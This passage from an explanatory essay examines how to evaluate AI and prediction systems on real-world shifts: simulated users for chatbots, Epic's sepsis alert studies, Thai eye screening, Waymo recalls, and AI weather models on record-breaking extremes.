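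A replay also stops after one reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. It could show whether a medical chatbot suggests the right condition, but not whether the patient takes notice. In the Oxford study, about half of the correct suggestions were lost at that step. Replacing the last reply also doesn't remove every trace of the old model. *EvalDetectBench* replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, and the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed.

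### Where real users are still needed

Simulated users are more useful for finding failures than for demonstrating success. If an agent cancels the wrong order for a polite customer who has supplied every detail, it will probably do the same for a customer who types three words at a time. The simulated customer may have caused the mistake, however, so a developer should read the transcript before attributing it to the agent. Simulated users also let a developer repeat a conversation with one thing changed, such as a vaguer opening message, which is hard to arrange with people. They can screen out clearly worse versions of an agent too, although the nine-agent study suggests that they are unreliable for comparing versions that perform similarly.

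Finding out an agent's success rate in use, whether some groups of users fare worse than others, and whether people act on good advice requires real users, but not for every task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

Developers could then use the results from human participants to correct the simulated success rate, using the method Badithela and colleagues devised for robots. If all the participants spoke Standard American English, the corrected rate could still be well above the actual rate for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

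## What happens to systems in use

When a hospital or a taxi company uses a system, it can see how the system handles real changes in patients or roads, at their natural frequency, and how people react to what the system does, without having to guess which changes to test. But this evidence is available only after people have begun to rely on the system. Nobody controls the changes, either, so several causes usually act together and are hard to separate.

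### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, so its results don't show what current AI can do. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients.

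*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes and raised an alert in 6,971 stays, yet it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. It identified only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics. Its AUROC, the chance that a random septic patient gets a higher score than a random patient without sepsis, was 0.63, whereas Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

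Much of that gap may come from a change of definition rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so under Epic's definition it could get credit for recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset.

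A real shift probably contributed to the gap as well. Later research, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. But we cannot tell from the Michigan figures alone how much of the gap came from the patients and how much from the definition.

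Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

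| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But all four health systems had first trained the new version on their own records, so the study doesn't show how well it would work at a hospital that skipped this step. In effect, each site tested a slightly different model on patients much like those in its training data, and the new version's AUROC still varied by ten points.

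Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than infections they catch in hospital. In the table, the two sites with the most early cases have the highest AUROCs. But those sites also include community and safety-net hospitals, while Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres with more complicated patients, and four sites are too few to separate the two explanations. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, so every hospital needs to check the model on its own patients.

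Alerts from a system in use can also change the labels used to evaluate it, a problem that does not arise with stored data. The study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics, among other criteria. A false alarm could prompt a doctor to order both, and so be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which is some evidence against this effect. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates may have included the effect too.

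Even with the patients and the definition fixed, the result depends on how researchers score the predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Under the first method, which is the usual one, a patient whose score rises once in a hundred readings can count as a success for the whole stay, even though the other 99 readings may not have helped the nurse who looked at them. The higher figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the lower one to a nurse deciding whether to act on the current score.

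### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, so Google and the country's health ministry began trials in 2018 of a deep-learning system for detecting this damage in photographs of the eye.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to find which features of the surroundings and the working day affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes it as one of the first published studies of its kind. Observation suits this purpose because researchers don't need to list possible shifts in advance, but it can't isolate causes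 the way adding blur to images with software can.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a separate study, measured a system's accuracy on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system read each patient's photographs on the spot and recommended whether to refer the patient, and retinal specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, judged against diagnoses agreed by specialists.

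That is a good result under real conditions, but it does not rule out problems in the clinics. The programme referred 2,412 of the patients, nearly a third. The reasons included eye disease, poor eyesight and photographs that could not be graded. Leaving a bad photograph ungraded avoids a wrong diagnosis, but the patient still has to see a specialist, and Thailand had a shortage of specialists. Testing such a system only on clear photographs would not show how often this happens.

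### Robotaxis on altered roads

Waymo's recalls in 2026 concerned closed construction zones on freeways and police officers' hand signals. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. In November, Waymo also paused its service in San Francisco after its cars got stuck on flooded streets.

Each of these situations changes the meaning or the state of a familiar road. A construction crew can close a lane that a car has used many times. An officer can wave traffic through a working red light. Water can cover the lane markings, and its depth is hard to judge. A car's training data may include separate examples of cones, police officers and puddles, but the car may still fail when they require a different decision from the usual one.

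None of this proves that Waymo had never simulated the scenes. The company might even have known about a weakness and judged it too rare to justify delaying the service. Running the recorded drive through the simulator would provide more evidence. If the simulated car also gets stuck, simulating that scene earlier could have revealed the fault. If it drives on, the simulator has left out something that mattered, perhaps the depth of the water.

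Recalls are also a poor basis for estimating how often a system fails, because they draw attention to the failures but not to the closed lanes that other cars passed safely. Ten failures in 50 construction zones would make the cars unfit for freeways, while ten in 50,000 might call for a narrow repair. Only the company's own logs are likely to contain both the number of failures and the number of construction zones the cars encountered.

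### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting avoids some of these difficulties. A forecast doesn't change the weather the way an alert can change a doctor's orders, and forecasters can compare it with measurements a few days later. The warming climate also keeps producing temperatures that a given place has never recorded.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. It takes the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and counts any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. These records are not independent,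 since one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models with HRES, a forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but on the record-breaking days HRES did better at almost every forecast range. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

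A local record isn't necessarily out-of-distribution for a weather model trained on global data. Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but temperatures that high are common elsewhere, and the model may have learned from those, as FourCastNet did from strong cyclones in other oceans.

### Why a forecast of the average misses extremes

GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. Even the best possible forecast of either kind tends to look bad on days chosen because they turned out extreme.

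Suppose the morning measurements are identical on five days, making afternoon temperatures of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C equally likely, and each occurs once. The average and the median are both 40 °C, so the ideal forecast of either kind is 40 °C every time. A second forecaster always adds three degrees to be safe and says 43 °C. The old record is 41 °C. In the table, the typical error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

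| Days included | Average temperature | Bias of the 40 °C forecast | Bias of the 43 °C forecast | Typical error, 40 °C | Typical error, 43 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 40 °C | 0 | +3 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Above 41 °C | 43 °C | −3 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Above 43 °C | 44 °C | −4 | −1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Over all five days the honest forecast is clearly better. On the record days it is three degrees too low and the exaggerated forecast looks perfect on average. Raising the bar to 43 °C increases the honest forecast's shortfall to four degrees, although the forecast itself has not changed and has no cap. In general, if μ is the ideal forecast of the average, *Z* the outcome and *u* the threshold for inclusion, the expected error on the chosen days is

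$$\mathbb{E}[\mu - Z \mid Z > u] = \mu - \mathbb{E}[Z \mid Z > u] < 0$$

as long as outcomes both above and below *u* were possible. Raising *u* can only make this more negative or leave it unchanged.

Judging forecasters only after disasters rewards those who always predict a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and simulated it with 10,000 cases. Across all cases, a forecast that used all the available information had a mean squared error of 0.67, while the same forecast with a large constant added had an error of 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the distorted forecast did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12.

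HRES is a single simulated future rather than an average, so it can be as extreme as the real weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also compared HRES with the average of many runs of the same centre's physics-based system. On record days, HRES had much smaller errors than that average. The average's larger errors aren't evidence that the system's equations failed to extrapolate, because averaging mutes the extremes in individual runs.

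Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this selection problem. They counted false alarms as well as missed records, and they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts, rather than the outcome, had gone beyond the old record. HRES still did better. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain their whole result. However, they treat the growing shortfall as strong evidence of a cap, and an ideal forecast of the average could produce the same shortfall.

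*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the same statistical method to turn every single-number forecast into a range of probabilities. The method assumes only that a higher forecast should never mean lower expected outcomes. A model that is always three degrees too cool is not penalized, because the method learns to correct the error. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even for record-level thresholds. The method makes its corrections using the same data on which it scores the models, so the results show how much information the forecasts contain, but a weather service might not be able to extract all of it in advance.

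### Scoring probabilities

Scoring a model's probability forecasts is a fairer test of how well it predicts record-breaking events. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same moment, and the share that exceed the record is the forecast probability *p* of a new record. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where *o* is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not.

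In the five-day example, the true chance of a record is 40%. A forecaster who says 40% every day scores 0.36 on each of the two record days and 0.16 on each of the others, for an average of 0.24. A forecaster who says 90% every day does better on the record days, scoring 0.01, but scores 0.81 on the others and averages 0.49. Averaging over all five days, including the ordinary ones, removes the reward for exaggeration.

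The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes past the record. Forecasters therefore also use a threshold-weighted score,

$$\int_u^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where *F(z)* is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, *y* is what happened and *u* is the old record. It adds up the errors in the forecast probabilities for every level above the record, on all days, whether or not a record fell.

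Dumé (2026) reported in June, in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspected AI ensembles would have similar trouble with extrapolation. Two studies from October suggest otherwise, at least for heat. Both compare AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles in *Beyond the record*. The table gives their improvement in threshold-weighted score over the physics-based ensemble, with ERA5 as the ground truth.

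| | Heat records | Cold records | Wind records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days ahead | 18% to 34% | 34% to 41% | 16% to 19% for three, −29% for the fourth |
| 10 days ahead | 2% to 10% | 9% to 17% | Positive for three, negative for the fourth |

GenCast-mini, the ensemble that did badly on wind, is a small version of a larger model, so its result may not apply to the full one. For wind well beyond the old record, two of the other three ensembles also did slightly worse than the physics-based one at ten days. For heat, the advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as temperatures went further past the record. When they passed it by two standard deviations of each place's monthly extremes, the improvement two days ahead was 55% to 62%.

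There are two reasons to discount that last figure as evidence of extrapolation. Only 28 heat cases in the year went so far beyond the record, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also gave such heat about eight times the probability that its actual frequency warranted, so much of the AI models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. Even at the level of the old record, about 99% of the improvement by one AI model, WeatherNext 2, came from days when no record was broken. For cold far beyond the record, by contrast, the AI models did better on the record days themselves, and WeatherNext 2's score there was about half the physics-based ensemble's.

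Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, because a city that opens cooling centres for a heatwave that never comes may hesitate to open them the next time. But avoiding false alarms is a different skill from anticipating a heatwave, and the overall score does not separate the two.

Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, at finer resolution and up to five days ahead, and found stronger evidence that AI ensembles can forecast the records themselves. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% and 11% to 21% for the two AI ensembles. In London in July 2022, the physics-based forecasts converged below the actual temperature as the day approached, and 12 hours ahead every one was too low. The AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures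 near the actual one.

Some of that advantage has little to do with AI. When Wessel and colleagues applied a statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, its share of missed records fell to between 9% and 16%, as low as the AI ensembles'. Its Brier score for records three days ahead improved by 14%, compared with 21% and 24% for the two AI systems. Weather services already make such corrections, so the smaller gap matters more to a service deciding whether to switch to AI.

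### Which data count as the truth

Both October studies needed a record of the actual weather. Most points on a global grid have no thermometer, so researchers use estimates that combine observations with a weather model. One such estimate is ERA5, made with an older, coarser version of the European centre's model. Another is the starting state of each HRES forecast, made with a newer, finer version.

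ERA5 and the HRES starting states differ most on record-breaking heat. On the fine grid for 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting states, but only 317,268 appeared in both. About half of the ERA5 records were therefore not records in the HRES starting states.

Such differences can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the errors of the single-number forecasts for 2020 against each estimate. The table gives typical errors two days ahead for HRES and GraphCast, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind. Every row uses records selected with ERA5, so the forecasts and cases stay the same when the estimate changes.

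| | Source of the answers | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| All temperatures | HRES starting states | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| Heat records | HRES starting states | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Wind records | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Wind records | HRES starting states | 1.16 | 1.51 |

GraphCast predicts temperature more accurately than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, GraphCast's training data, but less accurately when both are scored against HRES's own starting states. This is true of ordinary days as well as records. Zhang and colleagues had scored each model against its own source, a common practice meant to be fair to both, but one that measures their errors against different data. They also scored all the models against the HRES starting states, using versions of the AI models built for operational use, and HRES was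 again the most accurate. The table suggests that scoring against these states favours HRES, although one of those AI models had received extra training on data from the same source.

The evidence that AI models are worse at extremes is better for wind than for heat, because HRES had the smaller errors on observed wind records whichever source of answers was used. Choosing cases by observed records could still account for some of this, because an average smooths away sharp local peaks in the wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead looked at cases where both models had forecast a wind record, GraphCast did better than HRES when scored against ERA5 and about equally well when scored against the other source. The wind results therefore do not establish that AI models are unable to extrapolate.

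Ensembles have the same problem. When the HRES starting states replaced ERA5 as the reference, three of Van Velthoven's four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the level of the old heat record, though they mostly regained it further out. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which had extra training on those starting states. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles set up to start from the European centre's operational data. Both clearly won when scored against the HRES starting states, but their results against ERA5 were mixed. An older AI ensemble trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern.

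Real out-of-distribution data do not always settle which model is best. Two careful teams can rank models differently on the same forecasts of an unprecedented summer, because one averages over record days and the other over all days, or because they trust different temperature estimates. More data of the same kind will not resolve this. Researchers need to choose a score that suits the decision that depends on the forecast, and to check forecasts against reference data that none of the competing models helped produce.

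Weather stations come closest to providing such answers. Their readings are not fully independent, because both estimates already use them, but neither of the AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested had trained on them directly. At 5,778 stations, the two ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 7% and 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead, and 16% and 19% better three and a half days ahead. These gains are mostly smaller than those measured against the HRES starting states. The AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records completely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A city that issues heat warnings would do best to test its forecasts against thermometers in its own streets, and to fix the threshold and the score before the summer starts.
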